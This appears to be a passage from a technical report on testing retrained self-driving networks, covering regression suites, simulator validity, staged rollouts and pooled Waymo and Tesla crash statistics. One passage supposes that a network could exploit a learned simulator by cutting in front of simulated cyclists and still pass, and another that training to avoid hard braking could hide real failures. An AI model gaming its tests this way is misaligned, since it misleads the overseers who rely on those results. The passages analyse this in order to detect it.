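Zhao and colleagues show that neither random tests nor a suite organized by scenario type is always better at finding faults. Suppose a network has one fault, which causes a crash in one of every 10,000 scenarios in ordinary driving, and the developer can run 10,000 tests. If the tests are a random sample of ordinary driving, they have a 37% chance of missing the fault. A suite could instead divide the tests equally among 100 types of scenario. It will almost certainly find the fault if the fault occurs only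 in a type that makes up 0.1% of driving, but it has a 90% chance of missing the fault if that type makes up 10% of driving.

A suite is therefore good at finding faults in rare situations, but it may miss occasional faults in common ones, which shadow mode is better at finding. The model also assumes that repairs introduce no new faults, but retraining may introduce some.

### Sixty fixed and forty broken

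The developer can run both releases on the same scenarios and compare the results scenario by scenario. Suppose the old network passes 9,800 of 10,000 scenarios. The new one passes 60 that the old one failed and fails 40 that the old one passed, so its total is 9,820.

Only the 100 changed results help to show which network is better. If the two were equally good, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40, in either direction, would be about 0.057. This exact two-sided p-value is just above the customary threshold of 0.05. Treating the two totals as independent samples would give a p-value of about 0.30, so pairing the results makes the test much more sensitive.

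A lower p-value still wouldn't settle whether to ship the network. It fixes 20 more scenarios than it breaks, but people have to judge the 40 regressions by how severe they are and how often they would occur. Three fatal regressions would probably outweigh 60 fixed scrapes. Frequency can matter as much as severity. If each fixed scenario occurs once in 10 million miles and one of the regressions occurs once in 100,000 miles, that regression alone would cause more crashes than all 60 fixes prevent.

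The coin-toss calculation also assumes that the changes are independent. If the 40 regressions are variants of two recordings, the developer has found two problems and should count by recording. Some changes may be simulator noise. When Waymo ran the same software about ten times, a group's collision score usually varied by no more than 1.5% of the group's scenarios, or about six scenarios in a group of average size. Running the old network twice would show how many results change without retraining.

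Adding the old release's crashes to the suite also biases the comparison in favor of the new network. The old network fails these scenarios by definition, so the new one can only match or improve on it. If 30 of the 60 fixes came from such scenarios, a fair comparison would be 30 fixed against 40 broken.

### When the suite becomes a training target

Developers use a regression suite to find weaknesses, then collect similar examples and retrain. After many rounds, the network may pass because it has learned these particular scenarios. This can happen even if nobody trains on the suite, because developers choose between candidates by their scores. Suppose they test twenty candidates that are no better than the old network, and each changes 100 results independently. The best of them would show a net gain of about 19 by luck, so a gain of 20 would not be evidence of improvement.

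Favarò and colleagues describe "hillclimbing" metrics, which Waymo uses to check that successive releases are improving. They say these metrics are not meant to be the cost function in a formal optimisation. Keeping a metric out of training helps prevent overfitting to it, but repeatedly selecting networks by their scores on that metric can still produce one that is overfitted to it.

The usual remedy is a held-out suite, which the people training the network can't see. Each result they receive still reveals a little about the suite, so someone has to keep replacing its scenarios. But changing the scenarios makes releases hard to compare, which is one reason Kusano and colleagues give for using a fixed set. The developer can still compare releases by running the old network on the new scenarios too. The developer could then use a fixed set to check whether known failures have returned, and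 a changing, hidden set to measure improvement.

New scenarios don't help if the network has learned to exploit the simulator. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, notes that developers can use the same learned model both to update a policy and to audit the result. Xiaomi uses its world model for training as well as evaluation, according to *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026). If simulated cyclists always braked for the car, a network trained among them could learn to cut in front of cyclists and still pass new scenarios in that simulator. A separate simulator or a test track could expose the problem. Before each launch of driverless service, Waymo repeats about 70 scenarios on a track with the candidate software.

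### Hazards missing from the suite

A test suite contains only hazards that somebody has recorded or imagined. Kusano and colleagues checked theirs against 419 collisions that, according to simulation, would have happened if test drivers had not taken over. The suite had no comparable scenario for 106 of them (25%). Nearly half of these gaps involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unusual ways, so even a familiar situation had variants that the engineers had not thought of. The team added scenarios to cover the gaps.

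In *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025) propose a way to measure how well a test suite matches real driving. They sort scenarios into 32 categories by weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed, then compare each category's share of the suite with its share of real driving. Half the sum of the absolute differences is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with nothing in common. Because the shares of real driving are uncertain, the result is a range.

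The worked example from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues has 1,600 scenarios and deliberately includes extra bad weather, night driving and other hard conditions. The frequencies and extra weights they list imply a distance of about 0.11 between the suite and the assumed road mix, but they report a distance of between 0.001 and 0.005, which would be a nearly perfect match. The reported figure is much smaller because the example appears to estimate the real mix from counts in the same proportions as the suite. They acknowledge that suites and road estimates often come from the same data, and plan to address this.

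A suite with extra fog scenarios is less representative of real driving but better at finding failures in fog. Exposure weights can correct for the extra scenarios, but not for a category with no tests. If that category is rare, leaving it out barely changes the distance between the suite and real driving. For example, omitting a hazard that makes up one in 100,000 real scenarios raises the distance by only about 0.00001, even if that hazard causes most deaths.

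Developers can also track how often they discover new hazards. Waymo does this for scenarios that could cause severe injuries, according to Favarò and colleagues. A falling rate suggests that the list of known hazards is becoming more complete, but only for the networks that were driving when the rate was measured. Retraining can create danger in situations the old network handled so easily that nobody thought to test them.

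### When the simulator is also a learned model

If the simulator is a world model, its developers may retrain it too. A driving network could then pass a test it used to fail, or the reverse, without any change to its own weights.

*PrimeSim* (2026) runs the same eight policies in two learned simulators of robot arms and compares the results with those from a conventional simulator. For the policy that did best in the conventional simulator, one learned simulator underestimated the success rate by 18.3 points, while the other was within 7 points for every policy. Switching between the two learned simulators would therefore change that policy's measured success rate by at least 11 points.

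The software that runs and scores the tests can have a similar effect. In *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied a video model from Meta that had to distinguish physically possible events from impossible ones. They kept the model's weights fixed, revised the test software and ran each of 506 tests under four settings. Fixing an averaging error raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points but changed the results of 11 tests. Changing how the software combined the model's predictions raised accuracy by 2.6 points and changed 214 results, making 114 worse and 100 better.

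In the second case, accuracy rose even though the number of correct tests fell from 228 to 226, because fewer tests gave a clear majority verdict and so fewer counted toward accuracy. A check of majority verdicts would have missed 43 of the 114 regressions. The benchmark used video, not a driving simulator, so the numbers may not carry over, but a developer looks for the same kind of changes after retraining a driving network. Huo and colleagues recommend treating the test software as part of the system under test and giving every version its own identifier.

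A developer can deal with much of this problem by running both networks in the same version of the simulator. This means retesting the old network after a simulator update, because its earlier results are no longer a fair baseline.

Some simulator errors will still affect the old and new networks differently. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a world model learns from a particular driver's logs, so its predictions are unreliable for actions that driver rarely took. If most of the logs come from the old network, the simulator will be least reliable where the new network behaves differently, and those are the cases the developer most needs to check.

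Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence for a world model, from realistic images to measured agreement with real outcomes. The model's results would count as safety evidence only at the highest level. When they tested two driving world models, the one with better-looking video was worse at following the car's actions.

Xiaomi has some evidence that its world model, used as a simulator, agrees with real outcomes. It tested six versions of its driving network in the simulator and in real vehicles, and the versions ranked the same in both for hazardous lane changes and late braking. The correlation strengths were 0.88 for lane changes and 0.84 for late braking, but with only six versions, the 95% confidence interval for lane changes runs from about 0.24 to 0.99. The simulator may well be useful for choosing between candidates, but ranking them correctly doesn't show how often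 any of them would crash.

Zhao and colleagues show how to check whether a simulator reproduces the near-miss rate measured on the road. In their made-up example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, or 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, or 2.25%. The developer wants 95% confidence that the two estimates agree to within two percentage points, but the results give only 83%. An improved simulator produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios, or 2.9%, which meets the 95% requirement. The developer then runs 50,000 simulated scenarios and estimates the simulated rate at 2.83%, give or take 0.15 points.

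The real rate is much less certain than that, because the check allowed a difference of two points. The check also works poorly for rare crashes. A sample of 500 road scenarios would probably contain none, so a simulator that could never produce a crash would pass. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that proving a simulator is accurate also requires evidence about its physics and how its developers built it.

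### What a suite preserves

A regression suite can show that known failures stay fixed. If the retrained network passes a railway-crossing scenario that an earlier network failed, along with 300 random variants of it, the developer has 95% confidence that the network fails fewer than 1% of such variants, provided the simulator is accurate. The scenarios, recordings and pass standards remain useful for every later release, but the developer has to rerun each test on the new network because the old network's passes don't apply to it.

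The old network's overall crash rate doesn't carry over to the retrained one. Waymo's release reviews do use data from earlier approved versions that remain "behaviorally relevant". Favarò and colleagues say Waymo's reliance on this data may depend on how much the system has changed, but they give no numerical rule. The predicted collision rate combines real collisions and near misses from past driving with simulations of what else could have happened. Simulating the new network in those events can show which old crashes it would avoid, but not which new crashes it would have on miles where the old network had no trouble.

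A clean run can, however, raise φ, the confidence that the update did no harm. Suppose φ is 90% before testing and harmless updates always pass. A pass then raises φ to about 98% if the suite catches 80% of harmful updates, but only to about 92% if it catches 20%. A developer could estimate the catch rate by testing past releases that turned out worse than their predecessors, using the suite as it stood before each one shipped. For updates that cause deaths, there would be very few such releases to test.

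## Staged rollout as a source of evidence

A retrained network that has passed its simulated tests still has no record on the road. In a staged rollout, the developer installs it in a few vehicles first and widens its use only if the data stay acceptable. The miles from these early stages are evidence about the new network itself, so the developer can use them without arguing that it resembles the old one. But these miles are few, and the first vehicles to get a release are rarely typical of the fleet.

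### From test drivers to the whole fleet

Tesla gives new versions of FSD to its own employees first. Electrek reported in 2023 that version 12 had moved from the engineering test team to other employees, the last step before customers. These stages can be short. Quartz reported that in 2026, version 14.3 was still with employees when Elon Musk suggested that a wider release might come by the end of the week. BASENOR's *Tesla FSD V14.3.2 Rolls Out* (2026), citing the tracking site Teslascope, reports that version 14.3.2 reached about 15% of the fleet in three waves within 24 hours. The cars in the first wave had therefore been using it for less than a day when the third wave began.

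Robotaxi companies also have to decide when to remove the human from the driver's seat. Cruise, which has since closed, put its software through a supervised release process with test operators and then a driverless one, according to The Robot Report. Waymo carried members of the public in San Francisco with a specialist on board while it evaluated its hardware, software and operations (Waymo, 2022). Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says that safety-relevant software updates go through the same analysis as new cities and vehicle types.

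When Waymo approves a release, it also decides how to roll it out. Favarò and colleagues describe a plan, fixed in advance, for phasing it in across the fleet and in each city, with extra monitoring at the start. Waymo caps the total mileage and can give fewer miles to a city where it is less certain of the system, for example because it rains more there.

Such caps limit the harm a bad release can do. The hypothetical fleet drives 3 million miles a week, so 1% of it covers 30,000. Over that distance, even a release a hundred times as deadly as human drivers would have only about a 3% chance of killing someone. A week without a death at this stage therefore provides almost no evidence about the death rate.

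The plan also needs rules for stopping. In *Staged rollouts become safety evidence*, Sanghi (2026) describes "health gates", measurements that must stay within set limits for a set time before the next group of vehicles gets the update. In Sanghi's example, the rollout pauses if the software processes sensor data too slowly or restarts more often than before. These measurements can catch a network that overloads the car's computer, but not one that misjudges cyclists. Xu and colleagues recommend also monitoring safety and the quality of interactions with other road users, and returning to the previous version immediately if a threshold is crossed. They list Huawei among the companies that use staged releases with rollback.

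Tesla has withdrawn at least one release this way, version 10.3 in October 2021 (Lawler, 2021, *Tesla pulled its latest 'Full Self Driving' beta after testers complained*). In April 2026 it reportedly paused another after about a fifth of the fleet had updated (TeslaMagz, *Tesla puts 2026.8.6 on hold due to HW3 bugs*).

Sanghi notes that developers can fix some problems better by "rolling forward", or sending out a corrected version, than by rolling back. But a network retrained to correct the fault is a new release with no safety record yet, whereas rollback returns the cars to a network whose existing record still applies if driving conditions haven't changed.

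### How far a clean record reaches

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how much further a fleet can drive after an initial period without a mishap. A mishap could be any crash caused by the driving system, or only a fatal one. The assessor starts with some confidence that the vehicle's chance of causing a mishap is zero, or too small to matter over the period in question. The table shows how much prior confidence is needed.

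| Further distance, compared with the clean distance so far | Prior confidence needed for 90% confidence of no mishap | Prior confidence needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 67% | 82% |
| 3 times | 80% | 90% |
| 5 times | 84% | 92% |
| 100 times | 89% | 95% |

An assessor who starts with 80% confidence can be 90% confident of no mishap over a further distance three times as long as that already driven. With no prior knowledge, the formula from Littlewood and Strigini gives only a 25% chance of driving that further distance without a mishap.

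The calculation is another case of conservative Bayesian inference. The least favourable prior places all of the remaining 20% of doubt on a single mishap rate, low enough that the clean record could easily be luck but high enough to make a mishap likely later. If the further distance is three times the distance already driven, the worst rate gives a 61% chance of a clean record so far and a 77% chance of a mishap over the rest. The clean record lowers the doubt from 20% to 13%, so the worst-case chance of a mishap over the further distance is 77% of 13%, or 10%.

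In the last row, the assessor has to start out 89% confident to reach 90% confidence over a hundred times the distance, so the record adds almost nothing.

All these distances are fleet totals, and a growing fleet covers them sooner. If vehicles join at a constant rate, total mileage grows with the square of time, so it quadruples when the time doubles. A clean year that supports driving three times its distance therefore covers only one more year, instead of the three it would cover with a fleet of constant size. If it supports five times its distance, it covers about a year and a half. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, a manufacturer quadruples production after five clean years, and the period covered falls from 7.2 years to 4.5.

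A software rollout can grow much faster than a factory's output. If a release runs without a mishap in 1% of cars for a week, the whole fleet would cover three times that distance in only five hours. To keep each week's driving within three times the total distance already driven, the developer could expand the release each week, from 1% of cars to 3%, 12% and 48%, and reach every car in the fifth week. With a new release every six weeks, the whole fleet would then use each one for two weeks.

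Like the zero-crash formula, the method assumes stationarity, so Bishop and colleagues say that for cars sold to the public, it would apply only between upgrades. To include miles from before an upgrade, the developer has to show convincingly that the change did not reduce safety, which again requires an estimate of φ.

It is hard to defend the belief that a driving network is faultless, so Bishop and colleagues suggest assuming a small upper limit on its mishap rate instead. In their example, an assessor is 80% confident that the rate is below one in 100 million kilometres. The simple formula is then accurate enough for the first million kilometres. That distance is ample for a few test cars, but the hypothetical fleet would cover it in a day and a half.

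Under this method, one mishap removes all confidence. That is reasonable if a car has a serious crash in its first few thousand miles, but a network exactly as safe as human drivers has about an 18% chance of a fatal crash over 18 million miles. The method therefore suits the first stages of a rollout better than the full life of a release.

### How many miles it takes to notice a worse release

A developer can also calculate how likely an early stage is to reveal that a release is worse. Suppose the old release would average ten events of some kind over a certain distance, and the developer concludes that the new release has a higher rate if it has sixteen or more over the same distance. That conclusion would be wrong about 5% of the time when the rate has not changed. If the true rate has doubled, the test has an 84% chance of detecting the increase (its power).

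Detecting a doubled rate therefore takes enough miles to expect about ten events at the old rate. In the table, the old release is assumed to have the human crash rates given earlier. The table also includes a type of near miss that happens once per 100,000 miles.

| Event | Miles for ten events | Time if the whole fleet has the new release | Time if 10% of the fleet has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 1 million | 2 days | 3 weeks |
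| Police-reported crash | 5.3 million | 2 weeks | 18 weeks |
| Crash with any injury | 20 million | 7 weeks | 15 months |
| Crash with serious injury or worse | 48 million | 16 weeks | 3 years |
| Death | About 900 million | 6 years | 59 years |

With a new release every six weeks, a 10% stage could reveal a doubling only in near misses. Real intervals can be shorter. In *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, Roth counts 93 sub-versions of FSD in data going back to late 2021, or about one every two and a half weeks, though some may not have changed the network's weights.

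The safer the old release, the more miles it takes to detect a rise in crashes. If the old release crashed a fifth as often as human drivers, every crash figure in the table would be five times as large. Smaller increases also take many more miles to detect. For a 20% rise, the developer needs enough miles to expect about 190 events at the old rate. Even for near misses, that is 19 million miles, slightly more than the whole fleet drives on one release.

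Starting a staged rollout with fewer cars exposes fewer people to a bad release, but it also delays the data needed to tell whether the release is bad.

### Looking at the data every day

The 84% figure applies if the developer counts events once, at the end. In practice, a developer will check the count every day to stop a dangerous release early. Each check is another chance for a false alarm. With ten evenly spaced checks, each using the 5% threshold, a harmless release would trigger an alarm more than 15% of the time.

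Sequential tests are designed for checking data repeatedly as it accumulates. A simple test for a suspected doubling of the event rate keeps a score that starts at 1. The score doubles with each event and shrinks by a factor of e, or about 2.7, over each stretch of driving in which the old release would average one event. If the new release is no worse than the old one, the score has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching 20, however often the developer checks it.

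The drawback is a higher threshold, so after enough driving to expect ten events at the old rate, the alarm requires 19 events instead of 16. But it detects gross faults very early. If near misses became ten times as common, the alarm would typically sound after about six of them, or 60,000 miles, which a 10% stage covers in a day and a half. Staged rollouts are therefore much better at catching a badly broken network than one that has become slightly more dangerous.

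Uber has developed a sequential test for changes to its apps. Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019), in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, average the test over many possible sizes of effect, so the developer doesn't have to guess whether a fault will double a rate or raise it by a tenth. If V is the variance of the measured difference between the old and new versions, and τ is the variance of the differences expected in advance, the confidence interval extends on each side by

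√[V(1 + V/τ)(2 ln(1/α) + ln(1 + τ/V))].

At the usual 95% level, α is 0.05 and this is never less than about 3.03√V, compared with 1.96√V for a single planned test. Uber's method therefore needs at least 2.4 times as much data for equally precise results.

The test also has to account for repeated observations of the same person. When Zhao, Liu and Deb checked their results every hour for a week, the false-alarm rate was above 5% until they corrected for these repeated observations. A driver who passes the same awkward junction every morning would cause the same problem in a car fleet, because ten near misses there provide less information than ten in different places.

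Uber's example rollout gives the new version to 1%, 5%, 20% and 50% of users on successive days, and to everyone on the fifth. The rollout continues unless the test finds a significant difference. App developers can learn a lot in a day, because millions of people log in. The hypothetical fleet would drive only about 330,000 miles on the new release in the first four days. At the old rates, those miles would produce, on average, about three near misses and fewer than one police-reported crash, so the lack of a significant difference would be very weak evidence that the new release is as safe as the old one.

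Zhao, Liu and Deb also describe a stricter rule, under which a rollout moves to the next stage only once there is enough data to detect an effect of a chosen size. For cars, this rule works for near misses, but applying it to deaths would keep every release in its first stage for decades.

### How early results can mislead

More miles won't remove the bias that arises when the early vehicles differ from the rest of the fleet. A release that went to Phoenix first could look much safer than its predecessor only because injury crashes are rarer there than in San Francisco. Weather can have a similar effect if the old release drove through winter and the new one starts in spring.

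Tesla has chosen careful drivers for some early rollout groups. In 2021 Musk said that customers with a perfect Safety Score, Tesla's rating of how people drive, would get the FSD beta first, followed by those with 99 and 98, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Elon Musk shares FSD Beta rollout strategy, V10.2 release date*. In 2026 CBT News reported that Tesla had limited a version for older cars to high-scoring drivers and influencers. Choosing careful drivers probably makes the early stages safer, but it may also make the crash record better than it would be with ordinary owners.

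Roth analysed a public tracker where Tesla owners report takeovers. In early data on version 14.1, cars averaged about 9,300 city miles between critical takeovers. As version 14 spread, the estimate settled at roughly 1,500 to 2,000 miles, still well above the figure for version 13. Roth attributes the fall mainly to chance in a small early sample. Leaving out testers with under 50 miles changed the share of drives without a critical takeover by at most half a percentage point. Of 17 owners with usable data on both versions, 12 did as well or better on version 14.

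Excluding beginners doesn't remove other differences between early-access drivers and ordinary owners, so selection may still explain part of the fall. Whatever the cause, anyone who relied on the early figure would have overestimated the new version's performance about fivefold.

Supervising drivers can hide failures too. Roth compares Tesla's reported rate of one major crash per 5.3 million miles with one critical takeover per 1,950 miles in the tracker, which gives about 2,700 takeovers per crash. Many of these takeovers probably didn't prevent a crash, but they show how much drivers may be correcting. Suppose a release doubles the number of dangerous moments, but its jerky behaviour makes drivers more alert, so the share they miss falls by half. The crash rate stays the same until the developer removes the driver. A smoother release could have the opposite effect if drivers relax and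 stop catching its rare mistakes.

An engineering stage with trained drivers therefore gives limited evidence even when it goes perfectly. Tesla reports in *Article 39*, a page of evidence for European approval, that FSD caused no collisions in 793,000 miles across eight European countries. By the zero-crash formula, this puts the rate below about 380 collisions per 100 million miles. That limit is twice the American rate of police-reported crashes, and it applies only when those drivers are supervising.

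Near misses solve the shortage of data only if they predict crashes. Tesla's page allows a rough check because it compares FSD with manual driving on both measures. With FSD, automatic emergency braking activated 74% to 84% less often, depending on the type of road, while major collisions happened 40% to 69% less often. Predicting collisions from emergency braking would have overstated the reduction on every type of road.

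This comparison is between FSD and human drivers, so the error could be smaller when comparing two releases of the same software. It could also be larger if developers train the new network to avoid hard braking. Such training would reduce the count of near misses even if the car sometimes failed to brake when it should have.

### Choosing the cars by lottery

The developer could remove much of this bias by randomly choosing which cars get the new release and comparing them with cars that keep the old one over the same weeks. Place, weather and driving style would then differ between the groups only by chance. A staged rollout makes some cars wait anyway, so choosing them at random would take little extra effort.

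The two groups also have to be compared at the same time. Suppose the new release runs in 5% of cars during a dry week and 50% during a snowy one, and snow triples the near-miss rate for both releases. Over both weeks, the new release appears to have 67% more near misses per mile, although the two releases are equally safe. Zhao, Liu and Deb prevent this by keeping the groups the same size at each stage. A car developer could also compare the releases within each week and then combine the results, which would use data from every car still on the old release.

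Carmakers have run randomised tests of less critical software. In *An architecture for enabling A/B experiments in automotive embedded software*, Liu, Bosch and colleagues (2021) describe a system in which a car, when switched on, sends its identification number to a server. If the car is in the test group, the server replies with new settings, and the car keeps the old ones as a fallback. One carmaker used the system in 50 company cars for 18 months to test energy-management software. Liu, Bosch and colleagues found few or no earlier reports of such experiments in the car industry.

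With so few cars, a lottery can easily produce unequal groups, for example by putting most of the long-distance commuters in one of them. *Size matters?* (2021) describes a 28-car test that addressed this problem. The researchers recorded how the cars behaved for twenty weeks, used the data to form the two groups, and then tried new settings for two weeks. They did not tell the drivers the details of the experiment.

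No developer appears to have reported assigning releases of a driving network at random. Favarò and colleagues describe rollouts by city and share of the fleet, and say that Waymo checks whether the results match its predictions, but they don't mention random assignment. Tesla states that its comparisons are observational, not randomised, and that its fleet-wide studies don't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation.

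The company comma.ai, which makes a driver-assistance device, released a new end-to-end model to users of its experimental "nightly" software first. According to *openpilot 0.11*, those users then chose the fully end-to-end mode more often than the older way of controlling speed. But they had volunteered for experimental software, and their preference doesn't measure safety.

Tesla has enough cars for a useful experiment comparing two releases. Its customers drove nearly 2 billion miles with FSD in 2025, so half of the fleet would cover about 19 million miles a week. To detect a doubling of the event rate with 84% power when the old rate isn't known in advance, each group needs enough driving to expect about twenty events at the old rate. At one major crash per 5.3 million miles, that takes 106 million miles per group, or five and a half weeks. The result would still depend on supervising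 drivers, and Tesla would have to keep each release on half the fleet for longer than it often does. Waymo has far fewer miles, but its driverless service has no supervising drivers, and because Waymo owns the cars, it could randomly assign them to releases within each city.

A series of such experiments would also make a company's release history better evidence about φ, because the old and new releases would have driven in the same weeks, and their places and drivers would differ only by chance.

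## Fleet crash records that span many software versions

Waymo and Tesla publish pooled crash rates, which divide all the crashes over a long period by all the miles, whichever release was driving. Neither company publishes crash rates for individual releases. The pooled records are far larger than any single release could produce, but they describe the current network only if the releases were about equally safe.

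### What Waymo and Tesla publish

Waymo counts every crash involving one of its driverless cars, whoever was at fault. It compares the rates with its benchmark for human drivers in the same areas.

Tesla's most detailed figures come from its evidence for European approval and cover customers' cars in North America. A major collision is one in which an airbag or another single-use restraint fires. Tesla counts it against FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. The comparison group is manually driven Teslas with safety features such as automatic braking.

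| | Waymo | Tesla FSD (Supervised) |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Start of driverless service to June 2026 | January to October 2025 |
| Miles | 271.3 million | 1.91 billion |
| Person supervising in the car | No | Yes |
| Crashes per million miles, against the comparison group | Serious injury or worse: 0.01 against 0.21; any injury: 0.67 against 3.77; airbag in any vehicle: 0.29 against 1.61 | Major collision: 0.20 against 0.51 |
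| Split by release | No | No |

Tesla also publishes and updates a figure for miles driven per major collision. In November 2025 it was 5.1 million, based on 715 collisions, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025). For the twelve months to February 2026 it was 5.3 million, based on 830 collisions (BASENOR's *Tesla FSD Safety Data*). By July it was 5.5 million, compared with 2.2 million for manual driving with safety features, according to *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026) from the Chinese news site IT之家.

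Tesla compares these figures with a US average of about 660,000 miles per collision. But that average counts crashes in which a passenger vehicle was towed away, which is a different criterion from airbag deployment. Tesla says the most direct comparison is with its own manually driven cars. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman argued that the claims have too many holes to support any useful conclusion.

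Neither company publishes a death rate for its system. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare deaths with the human rate.

Of the two records, Tesla's comes closer to covering end-to-end networks. Version 12 brought an end-to-end network to city streets in early 2024, and highway driving followed late that year, so most highway miles from 2024 were driven with older code. Waymo's design is closer to a chain of models trained together. Its data page breaks miles down by city but not by software version, so outsiders can't tell which miles came before a particular change to the models.

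### What a pooled rate measures

If release i has crash rate λᵢ and drives mᵢ miles, the pooled rate estimates

(m₁λ₁ + m₂λ₂ + …) / (m₁ + m₂ + …),

which is the average of the releases' rates, weighted by mileage.

Suppose ten releases each have a rate of 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, and an eleventh, now on the road, has a rate of 5. Each drives 18 million miles, as in the hypothetical fleet that updates every six weeks. The pooled rate is (10 × 0.5 + 5)/11, or 0.91. This is below human drivers' rate of 1.09, even though the current release's rate is more than four times as high as theirs.

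The real record would be even less informative, because the expected number of deaths over all 198 million miles is only 1.8. Half of those expected deaths come from the eleventh release, which would have a 41% chance of causing no deaths in its six weeks of service. If the developer kept that release in service, the expected pooled rate would exceed the human rate after about nine weeks, three weeks after the release was due to be replaced.

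Waymo defends pooling crash records across software versions partly by arguing that recent driving dominates the total because its mileage has grown so much. The first half of 2026 does account for 37% of all its driverless miles, but six weeks of driving at that pace is only about 9% of the total. If the latest six-week release had twice the injury rate of its predecessors, the pooled rate would rise by about 9%.

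Tesla's twelve-month average has a similar weakness. A release that drove 5% of the miles at twice the usual collision rate would lower it from 5.3 million miles per collision to about 5.05 million.

Waymo also defends pooling crash data across software versions on the grounds that road-safety researchers routinely pool products. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, for example, combines data on several manufacturers' automatic braking systems to measure the technology's overall effect. Pooling is a reasonable way to find out whether Waymo's service has reduced injuries so far. Waymo assesses the safety of each new release separately, through its release reviews.

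### Have the rates stayed the same?

Pooling would be easier to justify if crash rates were stable from one period to the next. Waymo's pages for December 2025 and June 2026 allow a rough test. The published rates and mileages imply the crash counts below for the four areas on both pages. The last column shows how many crashes Waymo would have had in 2026 if each area had kept its earlier rate.

| | Through December 2025 | January to June 2026 | Expected in 2026 at earlier rates |
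|---|---|---|---|
| Miles | 170.7 million | 92.0 million | |
| Crashes with any injury | 122 | 54 | 69 |
| Crashes with an airbag firing | 48 | 30 | 26 |
| Crashes with serious injury or worse | 3 | 0 | 1.4 |

Injury crashes were 22% below expectation and airbag crashes were 17% above it. Chance could explain either difference, since the 95% intervals run from 43% lower to 9% higher for injuries and from 27% lower to 87% higher for airbags. The zero in the last row may be an undercount, because Waymo classifies serious injuries from police reports and lists a case as unknown until it gets the report. The counts could also be wrong if Waymo reclassified older crashes between the two pages.

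This is fairly good evidence that the average injury rate did not rise much in 2026, but weak evidence about any single release. If Waymo changed its software every six weeks, each release would have had about 16 injury crashes in these areas. A release that doubled the rate would have raised the half-year total from 69 to 85, which is still below the roughly 90 the test would need to detect an increase.

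Tesla reports that major collisions with FSD on urban collectors, the main streets within towns, fell from 0.67 per million miles in 2024 to 0.38 in 2025. By Tesla's test, a difference that large would have had a 0.04% chance of occurring if the rate had stayed the same. Pooling the two years would therefore make the 2025 software look worse than it was.

The overall collision rate was steady during 2025, at 0.18, 0.22 and 0.19 per million miles in the first three quarters and 0.21 in October. But there may have been a problem on local access roads, such as residential streets, where the rate rose from 0.24 in the first quarter (4 collisions) to 1.16 in October (15 collisions), while the rate for manual driving stayed close to 1. Variation this large between the four periods would arise by chance about once in 75 times on one type of road, or about once in 20 times on at least one of the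 four types. This is a reason to look at what changed, but it doesn't prove that a newer release was worse.

To choose a statistical model, Tesla also checked whether its daily collision counts varied more than a constant rate would produce. On urban collectors, the variance of the daily count of major collisions was 1.01 times its mean, where a constant rate would give 1. This is weak evidence that the releases were equally safe, because there was only about one such collision every two days. If half the releases had been three times as dangerous as the other half, the ratio would have been only about 1.13, which is hard to tell from 1 with 304 days of data.

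A shorter record covers fewer releases, but chance can affect its results more. In July 2026, Tesla said FSD was more than 5.2 times as safe as manual driving in Europe, using data that included six collisions. Later figures, reported by Reuters and relayed by Webull, included twelve collisions and lowered the claim to 4.1 times.

### Separating the software from the roads

Driving conditions also affect the crash rate, so they can offset the effect of a software change or shift the rate when the software hasn't changed.

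In the San Francisco Bay Area, Waymo's injury rate fell from 0.77 per million miles in the period through 2025 to 0.48 in the first half of 2026. Part of the reason may be that its cars moved to easier streets. Waymo adjusts its human benchmark to match where its cars drive, and the Bay Area benchmark fell from 7.47 to 6.71 when the 2026 miles were included. To lower the average that much, the benchmark for the new miles alone must have been about 5.3. Relative to human drivers on the same streets, Waymo's rate therefore fell by about 11%, rather than 37%. The same correction across all four areas reduces the apparent improvement in injury crashes from 22% to about 11%.

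The correction is incomplete because Waymo's benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day. It also gives no evidence about snow, which is rare in the cities where Waymo operates.

Tesla's largest shift was in the split between highway miles and miles on other roads. Highways made up 68% of FSD miles in 2024 and 63% in 2025, a drop Tesla attributes to version 13. The pooled rate of major collisions fell by 20% between the two years, but it would have fallen by 26% if the mix of roads had stayed the same. FSD had 61% fewer major collisions per mile than manual driving overall, but only about 49% fewer after adjusting both to the same mix of roads.

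The shift seems to be continuing. According to a critical blog post, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), the share of miles driven off highways rose from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report. At the 2025 collision rates, that increase would raise the pooled rate by about 7% even if the software stayed the same.

Motorhead also reports that, in federal data on Tesla's driver-assistance systems, crashes in which airbags deployed rose by 186% off highways and 160% on highways in the first nine months of 2026, and argues that they grew faster than mileage. But mileage also rose steeply, from 14 million FSD miles a day at the start of 2026 to about 29 million by late April, according to Electrek. To tell whether the newer releases are worse, an analyst would need the miles driven on each type of road over the same months.

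Manual driving in the same months is a control for weather and traffic. On urban collectors, the manual crash rate fell by 2% from 2024 to 2025, while the FSD rate fell by 43%, so milder weather is an unlikely explanation. The control doesn't account for changes in who uses FSD or when they turn it on. If more drivers began using it in easy traffic and took over in difficult traffic, the FSD rate would fall even if the network stayed the same.

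Changes in the rules for counting crashes can also look like changes in safety. Waymo (2025) notes that the federal crash-reporting order its data depend on changed in June 2025. In a letter to the federal regulator, Senator Markey's office said that Tesla had revised the method behind its safety claim.

### Reliability growth models

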